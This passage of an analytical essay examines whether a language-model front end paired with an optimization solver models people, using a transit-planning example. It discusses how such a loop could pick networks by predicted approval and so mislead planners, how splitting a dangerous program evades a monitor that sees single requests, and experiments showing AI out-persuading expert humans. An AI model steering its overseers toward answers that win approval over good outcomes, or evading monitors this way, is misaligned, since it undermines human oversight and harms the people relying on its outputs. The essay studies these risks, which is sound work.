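A human model can also be implicit. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even tasks that look independent of people contain a little information about the motives behind them. It is hard to specify a transit system without modelling people, since people will ride it. Abstract puzzles also reveal something about their designers, especially if the designers tuned them to encode a more human problem. Kumar and Garrabrant mention research by Shah and others that infers people's preferences from the state they have left the world in.

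Even a sudoku grid contains information about the people it was made for. It has exactly one solution, the printed digits often form a symmetrical pattern, and the difficulty suits someone with a pencil and half an hour. A reader could infer from a few hundred grids that the intended players like symmetry and tire easily. A transit-planning query reveals much more. A limit of 400 metres to the nearest stop reflects how far people are willing to walk. An objective that counts a minute's delay in one district as 1.7 minutes elsewhere reflects a political commitment, or a guess at one.

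Some readers of the essay argued that almost any practical vocabulary is human in this sense, except something like fundamental physics. Others replied that the purpose is to avoid particular hazards, so a definition that rules out everything except physics is the wrong one. The reply seems right for the transit case, because a limit on walking distance does very little to help the solver mislead anyone. A related objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that if designers reduce the total amount of human modelling, what remains may be mostly implicit and harder to inspect. An inspector can see that a trip table describes passengers, but may not guess that the factor of 1.7 encodes a prediction about which councillors will complain.

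### The solver after ten thousand queries

Whether the solver remains human-blind after ten thousand queries depends on whether it keeps anything from them. Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss this, but by the definition of human-blindness, a solver without memory remains human-blind, because its code does not change between queries and its answer depends only on the current one. Many solvers record dead ends during a search to avoid repeating them, but discard those records when the search ends. The ten thousand queries may together describe the planning office in detail, but that description is in the log, and only a component that reads the log can use it.

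Other solvers learn across queries. Engineers can train a solver to guess which part of a problem to examine first, or let it start from solutions to similar problems. Both methods work because real queries resemble one another, and that resemblance comes from the people who caused them. If 30% of the planners' queries require a direct hospital line, a solver could estimate that share from ten thousand independent queries with a standard error of about half a percentage point. It would store the share as how often a constraint appears, with no reference to hospitals, but it would still predict what the planners will ask for.

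How learning from earlier queries affects the solver depends on the signal it learns from. If the signal is the time it takes to find and prove the best answer, the solver learns the structure of the queries. This makes it faster and, as long as it finishes each proof, can change its answer only when several networks tie. If a time limit stops the search early, the solver returns the best network it has found so far, and what it learned from earlier queries influences which network that is.

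The solver could instead be trained on whether the front end accepted its answer or sent another query. The front end stops when the planners are satisfied, so this signal would indirectly train the solver on human approval. After enough queries, the solver may first try the networks that planners tend to accept. All its variables would still refer to streets and vehicles, and an inspector might find nothing that looked like a person. But the solver would no longer be human-blind, because it would contain a representation that predicts approval.

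Engineers can keep the solver from learning about people through its clients' problems by clearing its memory between clients, freezing it after training, or training it only on artificially generated problems. In a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant gave a Go program as an example of a capable system that does not model humans. Shah was concerned about much more powerful systems. He mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman system for science would be safe if it had learned nothing about people. An arbitrarily intelligent system with its own goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people around it, perhaps quickly. An integer-programming solver cannot do this, but a general learning system in its place might.

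### When steering requires a model

A system's abilities, as well as its components, can be evidence that it contains a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices alone.

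Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it sees the state completely. The agent takes a goal as input and follows a deterministic rule. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the largest number of steps in a sequence. The agent's failure rate is δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

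|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. If the agent fails half the time, the bound at depth 51 rises to 0.14, so even a rather unreliable agent must encode a good model if it can handle long sequences.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two bets. In the transit loop, the observer might want to know the chance that the planners approve a network with crossing lines. The agent must present such a network 100 times and announce at the start whether it will aim for at most k approvals or for more than k. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. The observer repeats the question for each k and notes where the agent changes its choice. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at around k = 30, the chance of approval is about 0.3. The observer learns how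 the planners react without questioning them or looking inside the agent.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet the paper's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the guarantee above useless for these agents. Still, a simplified version of the procedure recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

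The loop does not satisfy the premises exactly. Planners remember earlier maps and become suspicious, so their reactions are not fixed, and an office that has already approved a network cannot always return to its earlier state. A loop that talks to simulated planners comes closer because an engineer can reset them. No front end can see what a planner is thinking, and language models usually sample their outputs at random. These two gaps matter less because *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose at random. For random agents, the extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half and gives a looser estimate. The paper also proves a version that needs only goals with two alternatives each.

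The theorem's most important premise is that the agent can reach a range of goals. A loop that wins approval with one popular network has reached only one, so the theorem does not apply to it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not encode a world model. But if a loop could bring planners to approve, reject, postpone or ask for more buses, in whatever order its instructions specified and over many steps, an observer could use its behaviour to recover a model of how planners react. That would be a human model in the sense used here, because the planners' reactions would be part of the environment. If the solver is memoryless, the model would have to come from the front end and its transcript.

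The theorem's converse does not hold. A loop whose front end has an excellent model of people may still steer nobody, because nobody asked it to. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can know more about its environment than their method recovers, for instance if it plans badly.

### The good regulator theorem

Writers often cite Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) for a similar conclusion. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to events in a system, such as a control tower responding to the positions of aircraft. The event and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, is as low as possible.

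Conant and Ashby first prove that an optimal regulator varies its response to an event only when the outcome stays the same. If two responses to the same event led to different outcomes, shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy of the outcomes. Varying the response without changing the outcome achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's events, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that other optimal regulators need not be models and describe those as unnecessarily complex.

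*A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the theorem's original paper has been cited over 1,700 times and that people dispute whether it shows what its title claims. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the regulator follows a deterministic rule, which could be the same response to every event. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, also conclude that the title does not follow, because the theorem covers only the simplest regulators. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The theorem also uses low entropy as its standard of success, which is odd because a bus that is exactly an hour late every day has perfectly predictable arrivals.

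In the transit case, the events could be the planning office's moods, and the outcome could be its verdict. A loop that always returns the same popular network and always wins approval is an optimal regulator. It is also a model of the office by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though it may contain no information about anyone's mood.

Virgo and colleagues offer a weaker replacement that applies to more systems. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with new sensory information. The beliefs may be trivial, though, and another observer may attribute different ones. For the loop with the popular network, the belief might be just "the planners are in one of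 the moods in which they approve this". The theorem would hold, but an engineer would learn almost nothing about whether the loop could mislead the planners.

### Having a model and using it

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that definitions like Conant and Ashby's are too permissive because they cover systems that do not use an internal model. For Thobani, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. A front end that can predict a planner's reaction to a map meets this standard, but the solver's trip table does not, because the solver takes the table as given and predicts nothing about passengers from it.

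An agent may be able to use a model without using it. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with one. This distinction matters in practice for the loop, which contains a human model whenever its front end does, whatever the solver is like. A developer who says that the solver has no information about people and a critic who says that the system models them may therefore both be right.

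Not every use of the human model is a cause for concern. Aiming queries at networks the planners will approve makes the solver's search depend on their reactions, but working out what they mean by a request does not. The two uses can overlap, because a planner's likely complaint is sometimes the best evidence of what the planner meant. An inspector trying to tell them apart will learn much more from the reasons for each query and each choice among the answers than from the solver's code or the size of the language model.

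## The argument that the parts add up to the hazard

Because the loop contains a human model whenever its front end does, the case against the separated design needs only a few more steps. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote about single systems and did not set the case out for a loop, but their worry leads to it:

1. The front end models people.
2. The solver optimizes strongly.
3. The loop lets the front end direct the solver's search.
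4. Therefore the loop as a whole optimizes strongly with a model of people.

If the conclusion follows, the planners face the same hazard from the two-part system as they would from a single program that both searched for networks and modelled its audience.

### Testing the steps

Few people would dispute that the front end models people, but the hazard requires the narrower ability to predict what these particular planners will approve. A front end may model people in general well and still predict that an office that cares only about the hospital will complain about crossing lines. If its predictions about the office are no better than guesses, choosing networks by predicted approval amounts to choosing at random, and the planners' approval is about as informative as it would otherwise be.

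The solver's strength is easy to establish, because no search can beat a solution that the solver has proved to be the best. But the proof covers only what the query describes. If the query has variables only for bus lines and vehicles, the solver will never return a plan with a tram or a cheaper fare. Strong search is also harmless where there is nothing bad to find. A sudoku has only one solution, so a front end that sends it to a solver cannot pick a flattering answer.

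The claim that the loop "lets" the front end direct the search is true of every loop, even one whose front end directs the solver only as a typist directs a printer. The conclusion also requires coupling.

The same gap appears in the phrase "with a model of people". A car's navigation program searches a huge number of routes, and its voice assistant models people well enough to understand a mumbled address. The car has both strong search and a model of people, but the model doesn't guide the search because the assistant only passes on the address. If the assistant instead chose routes that took hungry drivers past a sponsor's restaurants, its model of people would be guiding the search, even though the car still had the same two programs.

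A valid version of the argument has to include that condition. Suppose the front end uses predicted approval to write queries or choose among answers. Suppose also that some networks within the constraints would win more approval than the good ones but be bad for the city's residents, and that the search is strong enough to find them. Then the loop will tend to return those networks, and the planners' approval will be poor evidence of quality. Engineers would have to check each condition in the particular loop, because the presence of a language model and a solver establishes only the strength of the search.

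### How far a choice of queries can steer

The valid version of the argument matters much only if a front end can steer a solver substantially without writing its predictions into the queries. A result in *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) suggests that it can. ParetoChat is a language-model interface to an existing optimizer for problems with several conflicting objectives. The model turns a person's requests into settings for the objective, but it cannot add constraints or otherwise change the problem.

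Let X be the set of designs that satisfy the constraints, and let z(x) be the list of scores for design x, such as its time saved and its cost. Let F be the set of rules that the optimizer supports for combining those scores into one number to maximize. For each rule f in F, the solver returns a design, whose scores are z\*(f). Finally, let W be the value that the person places on any list of scores. Ceyhan shows that

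max over f in F of W(z\*(f)) ≤ max over x in X of W(z(x)).

The left side is the best value the person can reach by choosing among the supported objectives, and the right side is the best value of any permitted design. The left side cannot be larger, because the solver returns only permitted designs. The two sides are equal when at least one supported objective leads the solver to a design the person values most. Somebody who can only adjust the settings may therefore do as well as somebody who could inspect every design.

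In Ceyhan's paper, W belongs to the user, and the bound is about how well the system can serve that user. But the derivation requires only that W assign a number to each list of scores. The front end's predicted approval does this too, so the bound still holds if predicted approval replaces W. This substitution, which Ceyhan does not make, gives the result a less welcome meaning. If the front end can send enough different queries and keeps the answer with the highest predicted approval, it ends up with the permitted network that has the highest predicted approval, even though the solver never receives the predictions.

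Suppose a city has three possible designs, each with a score T for time saved and a score V for visible amenities, such as glass shelters and planted stops near the town hall. Residents care mostly about time, so the true value of a design is 3T + V. The planners see drawings, which show shelters much more clearly than saved minutes, and the front end predicts their approval as T + 3V.

| Design | Time saved (T) | Visible amenities (V) | True value (3T + V) | Predicted approval (T + 3V) |
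|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 25 | 27 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 15 | 29 |

The front end sends three queries that differ only in how they weight time and amenities. With weights (1, 0), only time counts, and the solver returns A. With weights (1, 1), the totals are 12, 13 and 11, so it returns B. With weights (0, 1), only amenities count, and it returns C. A careful analyst might send the same queries to explore the options, and the solver can prove that each answer is the best one for its query. The front end then compares the three answers by predicted approval and presents C, which is worth less than half as much to residents as A.

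In this example predicted approval is a weighted sum, so the front end could have gotten C from a single query with weights (1, 3). An inspector who read that query might ask why amenities counted three times as much as time. The inspector would find nothing to question in the three neutral queries, because the harm comes from the choice among their answers.

Choosing by predicted approval is not always harmful. If the planners judged designs as residents experience them, predicted approval would be 3T + V, and the same procedure would present A. The 17-point loss occurs because the planners' approval differs from what is good for the city, and the loop chooses the network by predicted approval.

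The condition for equality also shows how a designer could limit the steering. Ceyhan points out that weighted sums generally reach only some of the efficient designs, meaning those that no other design beats on one score without losing on another. Suppose we add a design D to the example, with scores (4, 7.5). D is efficient, but a weighted sum never selects it. The average of B and C is (4, 8), so at least one of them always scores as well as D, and one scores better whenever amenities have any weight. Now suppose the planners refuse any design that saves less than 3 units of time, and otherwise prefer the most amenities. They would like D best, but a front end restricted to weighted sums can only offer them B. Residents gain from the restriction, since B is worth 25 to them and D only 19.5. In another city, residents might most need a design that weighted sums cannot reach, and the restriction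 would prevent even an honest front end from offering it.

### Proofs that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The three designs use invented numbers to show that the hazard is possible. Two papers from 2026 prove the more general claim that safety does not carry over from a system's parts to the whole.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "anything that has all of these capabilities also gains that one". The analyst starts with a set of capabilities and applies the rules until they add nothing new. The original set is safe if the result contains no forbidden capability. Spera's counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. A system with just u₁ or just u₂ is safe because the rule does not apply to it, but a system with both gains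 f and is unsafe.

Spera adds that the failure cannot occur if every rule requires only one capability, because anything two joined systems could reach, one of them could already reach alone. He also acknowledges that the failure "is not a new mathematical observation". Logicians and computer scientists have long known of similar cases, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions. Spera claims as new his application of the idea to AI agents and his methods for checking combinations of capabilities. He works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods. His commercial interest is a reason for caution about his broader claims that developers need such checks, though it does not affect the proof, which a reader can check in a minute.

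In Spera's terms, u₁ could be "models people", u₂ "searches strongly" and f "finds networks that win approval without being good". The theorem would then classify the loop as unsafe, but only because whoever wrote the rules had already assumed that the first two capabilities are enough to produce the third, which the argument about the loop was supposed to establish. Another analyst could write a rule with a third requirement, "uses predicted approval to direct the search". Under that rule, a system containing a language model and a solver would count as safe until predicted approval directed the solver's search. The mathematics is equally correct in both cases, so a city cannot use it to determine which rule describes its own system.

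Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. He presents this as evidence that joint requirements are common, not that any of them caused a safety incident.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, treat an agent as a program that repeatedly asks a computer to run other programs. An agent is unsafe if it ever requests a program from a forbidden class. Most of the paper concerns single agents, but one section shows that two agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In its example, one agent sends a number to the other and stops. The second agent requests a forbidden program if it receives one particular number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe in isolation, whatever its input, but together they are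 unsafe if and only if the number sent is the one the second agent is waiting for.

Franco and Gershenson then prove that there is no list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both its members are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, and so are sender 2 and receiver 1, so the list must include all four. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 are both on the list, and they are unsafe together.

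Certifying the solver alone is therefore not enough, and neither is certifying each component separately. Another of their constructions splits a dangerous program into two halves. One half encodes its input by doubling it and adding an odd number. The other decodes the result and then does what the dangerous program would have done. Neither half behaves like the dangerous program, so a monitor that sees only one request would let it pass, even if the monitor could recognize the dangerous program perfectly. A monitor that sees both requests could at least examine the combination. In the transit loop, someone who inspects only the solver sees three ordinary optimization problems. The full transcript also shows which answers the front end discarded.

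These proofs show that safe parts can form an unsafe combination, but not that a front end and a solver do. The receiver is unsafe in combination because its designers gave it a dangerous routine and a password, and an integer-programming solver has neither. Both papers also define danger as reaching a forbidden item, whereas design C is lawful, affordable and wrong only because the city could have had A. Franco and Gershenson remark that a collection of agents, looked at all at once, is just a bigger agent. This suggests testing the loop as a whole, which is often practical because the same engineers run both components.

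Such failures also occur in software that nobody designed to fail. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents whose scaffold changes as they save memories, revise their prompts and add tools. In one example, a prompt update adds Bob to an authorized group, and a separate memory update adds a bank account that the group may use. Either update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account. The researchers tested pairs of updates with neither update applied, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe and still did the task in the first three cases.

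In 43 of these pairs, the agent became unsafe when both updates were active: 22 of 157 on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. Zhang and colleagues also found 18 sets of three updates that failed only when all three were present. None of the tests involved a solver, and the experiment used one fairly small language model, so the rates are not evidence about transit loops. But the results show that checking parts separately misses real failures, and that most tested combinations caused no trouble.

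### Consultants have solvers too

A person with a calculator combines a human model with computing power that no unaided person has, and nobody regards the pair as a hazard. The objection is stronger with a solver, which transport consultants have used for decades. A consultant who knows what a council likes can run the model forty times and take the most attractive result to the meeting. By the numbered argument, this consultant and the software are exactly as dangerous as the loop. The same would be true of an honest consultant who runs the model once and reports the result, which is absurd.

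The objection defeats the numbered argument, because having both parts cannot be what makes a system dangerous, but it leaves the version that requires coupling intact. Under that version, only the consultant who picks networks to please the council counts as dangerous, and most people would agree. Cities can already protect themselves against such consultants by hiring a second firm, publishing the model or holding a public inquiry, and a consultant whose network fails may lose the next contract.

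A front end adds speed and reach. It can run forty variants in the time a consultant needs to set up one, and do so for every city that buys the product. If it wrongly treats planted stops as a sign of a good network, all of those cities get the same error, and a second opinion from the same product will not catch it. On the other hand, the loop can record every query and every rejected answer, and few consultants would volunteer such a record.

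### The solver optimizes networks, not people

The second objection is that the solver's variables are streets and vehicles, and no setting of them amounts to inventing an argument, flattering a councillor or exploiting someone's fear of losing an election. A program that searched through millions of possible messages for the most persuasive one would be optimizing its effect on people. The transit solver can at most produce an unusually bad network that the planners will accept. On this view, "strong optimization with a model of people" is a misleading description of a system that arranges bus routes.

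But people react to things as well as to words. Suppose a snack company searches thousands of recipes for the one that a tasting panel scores highest. Its variables are salt, fat and potato, but the crisps will be hard to stop eating. Likewise, if the front end keeps the networks that it expects the planners to like, their expected reactions determine the final network, even though every variable refers to a street.

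The objection works better as an argument that the damage is limited. The loop can exploit the planners' mistakes only as far as the permitted designs allow. In the three-design example, the worst possible loss was 17 points, and a tighter constraint on time saved would have reduced it. Some fields, such as theorem proving, leave very little room for exploitation, because a separate proof checker can check each proof and will reject an invalid one, however attractive. But the front end still chooses which formal statement to prove. It could pick one slightly weaker than the user wanted, and a hurried reader may not notice.

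### The front end on its own

The most damaging objection is that the loop could be dangerous, but the solver would contribute little to the danger. A frontier language model may already combine strong search with a model of humans. If so, designers who keep information about people out of the solver have secured the less dangerous component, and the argument about how the two parts add up hardly matters.

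The evidence on persuasion supports this objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic.

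The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. Every group of human persuaders did worse.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

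The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to professional canvassers.

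The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without that limit, it wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely tracked its persuasive effect, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also poor at noticing a partner's false claims. These results weaken the link Kumar and Garrabrant drew between manipulation and a detailed psychological model. A front end may not need to know which mistakes a particular planner makes if it can produce plausible claims faster than the planner can check them.

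In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading offers little reassurance about a transit network, because a council may vote within days of the conversation and the lines may run for decades. The larger doubt is whether paid volunteers discussing policy with a stranger resemble planners, who have colleagues, data and a professional reputation. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, 5.4 points against 7.0.

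The evidence on search is more mixed. Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, gave six frontier models 200 optimization problems from ten fields and asked for complete solutions without a solver. The best model satisfied every constraint in 65.0% of the problems, and no model came within 0.1% of the optimum in more than 30.5%. The fields closest to transit design were facility location (choosing which sites to open and which customers each should serve) and vehicle routing. On average, the models satisfied the constraints in 85.0% of the facility location problems and 41.7% of the vehicle routing problems, but they found no optimal solutions in either field.

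*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates what a solver adds by testing twelve models on 329 combinatorial puzzles, once unaided and once with a Python environment that included general-purpose solvers. GPT-5.5, the best unaided model, improved from 66.9% to 80.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, improved from 18.5% to 70.5%. The average gain was 28 percentage points for the six leading commercial models but only about 20 for all twelve, and one model did slightly worse with the tools. The benchmark exaggerates the models' weakness because it includes only problems that at least one frontier model had failed. On an easier set, GPT-5.5 scored 87.6% unaided and gained only four points from the tools. Both benchmarks predate newer models, so they probably understate what the best systems can now do alone.

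Misleading the planners does not require exact optimization, however. In the experiment by Tso and colleagues, solutions that satisfied the constraints reached on average between 89% and 96% of the best possible value, depending on the model. A network with 95% of the maximum predicted approval would probably win the vote as easily as the perfect one. The solver may therefore contribute to a deceptive loop mainly by reliably meeting the constraints. A network that exceeds the budget fails once someone adds up the costs, however much the planners like it. A solver removes that kind of failure, so the bad networks that remain are those that pass every formal check. The solver helps most when the constraints are tight and numerous, and little when almost any network would be affordable.

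The comparison can also favour the solver. If the front end designs the network by itself, the planners have to trust its judgement and its explanation, and the persuasion experiments suggest that they would have trouble resisting a bad explanation. If the loop only translates the planners' objective and returns the answer unfiltered, they also receive the solver's proof. A second program can check that proof directly, even if the front end describes it misleadingly.

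## What comes back from the solver and who judges it

The passing rule determines whether the planners get the solver's answer unfiltered. The same front end and solver can run under at least five such rules, and the table shows how each applies to the transit network.

| Loop | Steps | Does selection fall on predicted approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Request → query → network → planners decide | No, unless the front end writes its prediction into the query |
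| User as judge | Request → query → network → planners object → new query → … → planners accept | Mostly on actual approval |
| Front end as judge | Request → several queries → several networks → front end keeps one → planners decide | Yes |
| Simulated person as judge | Request → query → network → simulated planner objects → new query → … → planners decide | Yes |
| No review | Request → query → network → buses run → results → new query | Only if the objective or the results stand in for approval |

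### Selection inside and outside the running system

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish two places where selection can favour outputs that fool an inspector. One is outer-loop optimization, which happens between versions of a system, when engineers reject and rebuild flawed versions but let through the flaws they miss.

In-loop optimization happens while the system runs. A program that models its inspectors can discard a network because they would object to it, before they see it. Kumar and Garrabrant consider outer-loop pressure weaker and less worrying. They argue that human modelling makes the bias towards fooling people much worse, because selection then happens in-loop, where the system encounters it more often. A vendor that rebuilds its program every week makes about fifty outer-loop selections a year, while a front end that compares forty networks per request makes nearly as many in-loop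 selections for one city in one sitting.

They give no measurements, and the comparison could come out differently. A developer might use automated graders to test thousands of versions overnight. Any resulting bias stays in the program for every customer, whereas selection within one conversation ends when the conversation does, unless the transcript is used in later training.

When the planners themselves judge each network, the loop selects for their actual approval. This selection does not have to make their approval weaker evidence that a network is good. Suppose half of all candidate networks are good, and the planners approve 80% of good networks and 20% of bad ones. If the front end ignores their earlier objections when proposing networks, the first network they approve has a 0.8 probability of being good, however many they rejected before it. Their approval becomes weaker evidence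 if the front end learns from their objections which flaws they look for, and its later proposals contain mainly other kinds of flaws.

The planners' audit is independent of the system when the system returns a single answer to a faithful query. It loses that independence when the front end or a simulated person judges the networks first, because the planners then see only networks already filtered by a prediction of their verdict. If the planners don't review the output, there is no audit.

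### The user as judge

ParetoChat, the interface behind the earlier bound on steering through queries, lets the user judge each answer. Ceyhan, who works at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, built it from several language-model components around an ordinary optimizer. A round proceeds as follows:

1. One component sorts the user's message into a request for a new solution, feedback on the last one, or a request for a summary.
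2. For a new solution, another component reads the problem description, the earlier solutions and the user's reactions. It then chooses a rule for combining the objectives, such as a weighted sum, a set of target values or a strict order of priority.
3. The solver optimizes that rule. If it returns a solution the user has already seen, the system adjusts the rule and tries again, up to three times.
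4. A presenting component shows the user the solution, its scores and the rule behind it, and asks for a reaction. The system stores the reaction as context for later requests.

Nothing in this loop compares answers on the user's behalf. A prediction of what the user would approve of can enter only in step 2, where a language model infers what the user probably meant.

An example conversation in Ceyhan's paper shows how much that step can matter. The user wants one of 14 delivery plans that trade cost against average delivery time, but cannot see the list. When the user asks for balance, ParetoChat returns a plan costing €9,000 with a delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asks for something around 30 minutes. The list contains a 30-minute plan for €100,000, but ParetoChat returns a 34-minute plan for €25,000 and explains that it searched for a time as close as possible to the target.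 Ceyhan attributes the choice to the user's earlier request for balance, but a user who read the explanation would reasonably conclude that no faster plan existed. The user replies that the cost has increased too much, a judgement based partly on a misleading description.

To test the system without recruiting people, Ceyhan had a language model play the user. A hidden value function scores every solution. Neither ParetoChat nor the simulated user has the function, but the simulated user can look up the score of each solution it receives and uses the scores to decide what to request next. The simulated user can request solutions at most 15 times.

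The test problems were knapsack problems, where the task is to select items under a weight limit to maximize two, three or four totals, and set-partitioning problems, where the task is to choose groups so that every element belongs to exactly one group. One version of the value function was a weighted sum of the objectives. The other was nonlinear and penalized squared distance from each objective's best achievable value.

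Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established methods. In the reference-point method, the user states a target for each objective. In NIMBUS, the user marks which objectives should improve, stay the same or be allowed to worsen. Both methods can return several solutions at once. The table shows how far the value of the final choice fell short of the best possible value, as a percentage of the difference in value between the best and worst efficient solutions. Each figure is an average of 30 runs.

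| Problem | Value function | ParetoChat | Reference point | NIMBUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | Linear | 0.84 | 2.82 | 0.96 |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | Linear | 4.15 | 1.60 | 6.36 |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | Linear | 6.46 | 1.58 | 6.18 |
| Set partitioning | Linear | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | Nonlinear | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | Nonlinear | 3.29 | 0.71 | 1.53 |
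| Knapsack, 4 objectives | Nonlinear | 3.42 | 1.21 | 2.54 |
| Set partitioning | Nonlinear | 1.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

ParetoChat's main advantage was that its user had to look at fewer solutions, 5.3 to 6.6 on average, compared with 8.7 to 25 for the other methods. The quality of its solutions was less consistent. With the linear value function, it found the best solution in 15 of 30 runs on the two-objective knapsack problems, but in only one of 30 on the three-objective ones. With the nonlinear function, it had the largest gap on every type of problem. Its results on the larger knapsack problems improved when the simulated user kept making requests for longer.

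These numbers measure how well the loop finds solutions its user will approve. They don't measure whether the loop would mislead the user, because the same hidden score determines both the simulated user's approval and the solution's true quality, so no bad solution can look good in this experiment. Ceyhan also warns that real people change their minds, stop early and may choose differently depending on where they started, so a fixed value function is only a benchmarking device.

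Ceyhan then applied ParetoChat to past delivery data from two cities, one with 349 orders and the other with 449, each with 284 couriers. The objectives were total pickup delay, total delivery delay and total travel time to the pickup points. In the larger case, the user asked for the smallest delivery delay. ParetoChat translated this as a weighted sum with 0.8 of the weight on delivery delay, and the solver returned 288 minutes. The user asked for the minimum again and got the same weights and answer. A third request raised the weight to 0.9 and lowered the delay to 285 minutes.

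The translation matched the request only when the user asked for the "lexicographic" method, the technical name for a strict order of priority. That solution had the same 285-minute delay as the previous one, but it added six minutes of pickup delay and improved nothing. This could happen because the company's optimizer does not guarantee the best solution. In the other city, ParetoChat had translated a very similar request as a strict priority on the first attempt.

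Ceyhan concludes that the system must show its parameters and let users correct them. That safeguard worked here because the user knew the word "lexicographic". A planning office might accept 288 minutes as the minimum and base its decision on that figure.

### The front end as judge

Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, had a language model do the judging. A person describes their priorities in ordinary language, and the model chooses for them from an existing list. One list contained 4,938 university exam schedules produced by an optimizer. None of the schedules was better than another on every measure, such as how many students have two exams at once or three in a row.

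The researchers tested two procedures. In the first, the model proposes a weight for each measure, an ordinary program finds the schedule with the highest weighted score, and the model criticizes that schedule and revises the weights. In the second, the model picks one schedule from each of 24 random batches of 32 and then chooses among those 24. The model therefore selects the final schedule twice on predicted preference, and it evaluates at most 768 of the 4,938 candidates.

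To judge the results, Jovine and colleagues had the person who wrote the priorities rank a short list of the best options. Both procedures generally did better than random choice, an equal-weighted average and a single request to rank everything. The weight-setting procedure did well mainly where a weighted sum could reproduce the person's ranking. Four other people who received the same written priorities varied widely, and many of their first choices were not on the short list. A written request therefore leaves considerable room for interpretation, and in this loop the language model supplies the interpretation.

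The system is designed to choose a schedule by predicted approval, which is probably a small risk for exam schedules. A registrar can count the clashes in the chosen schedule, and the optimizer has already removed any schedule that another beats on every measure. But that filter does not guarantee a good choice, since the amenity-heavy network C in the three-design example would also have passed it.

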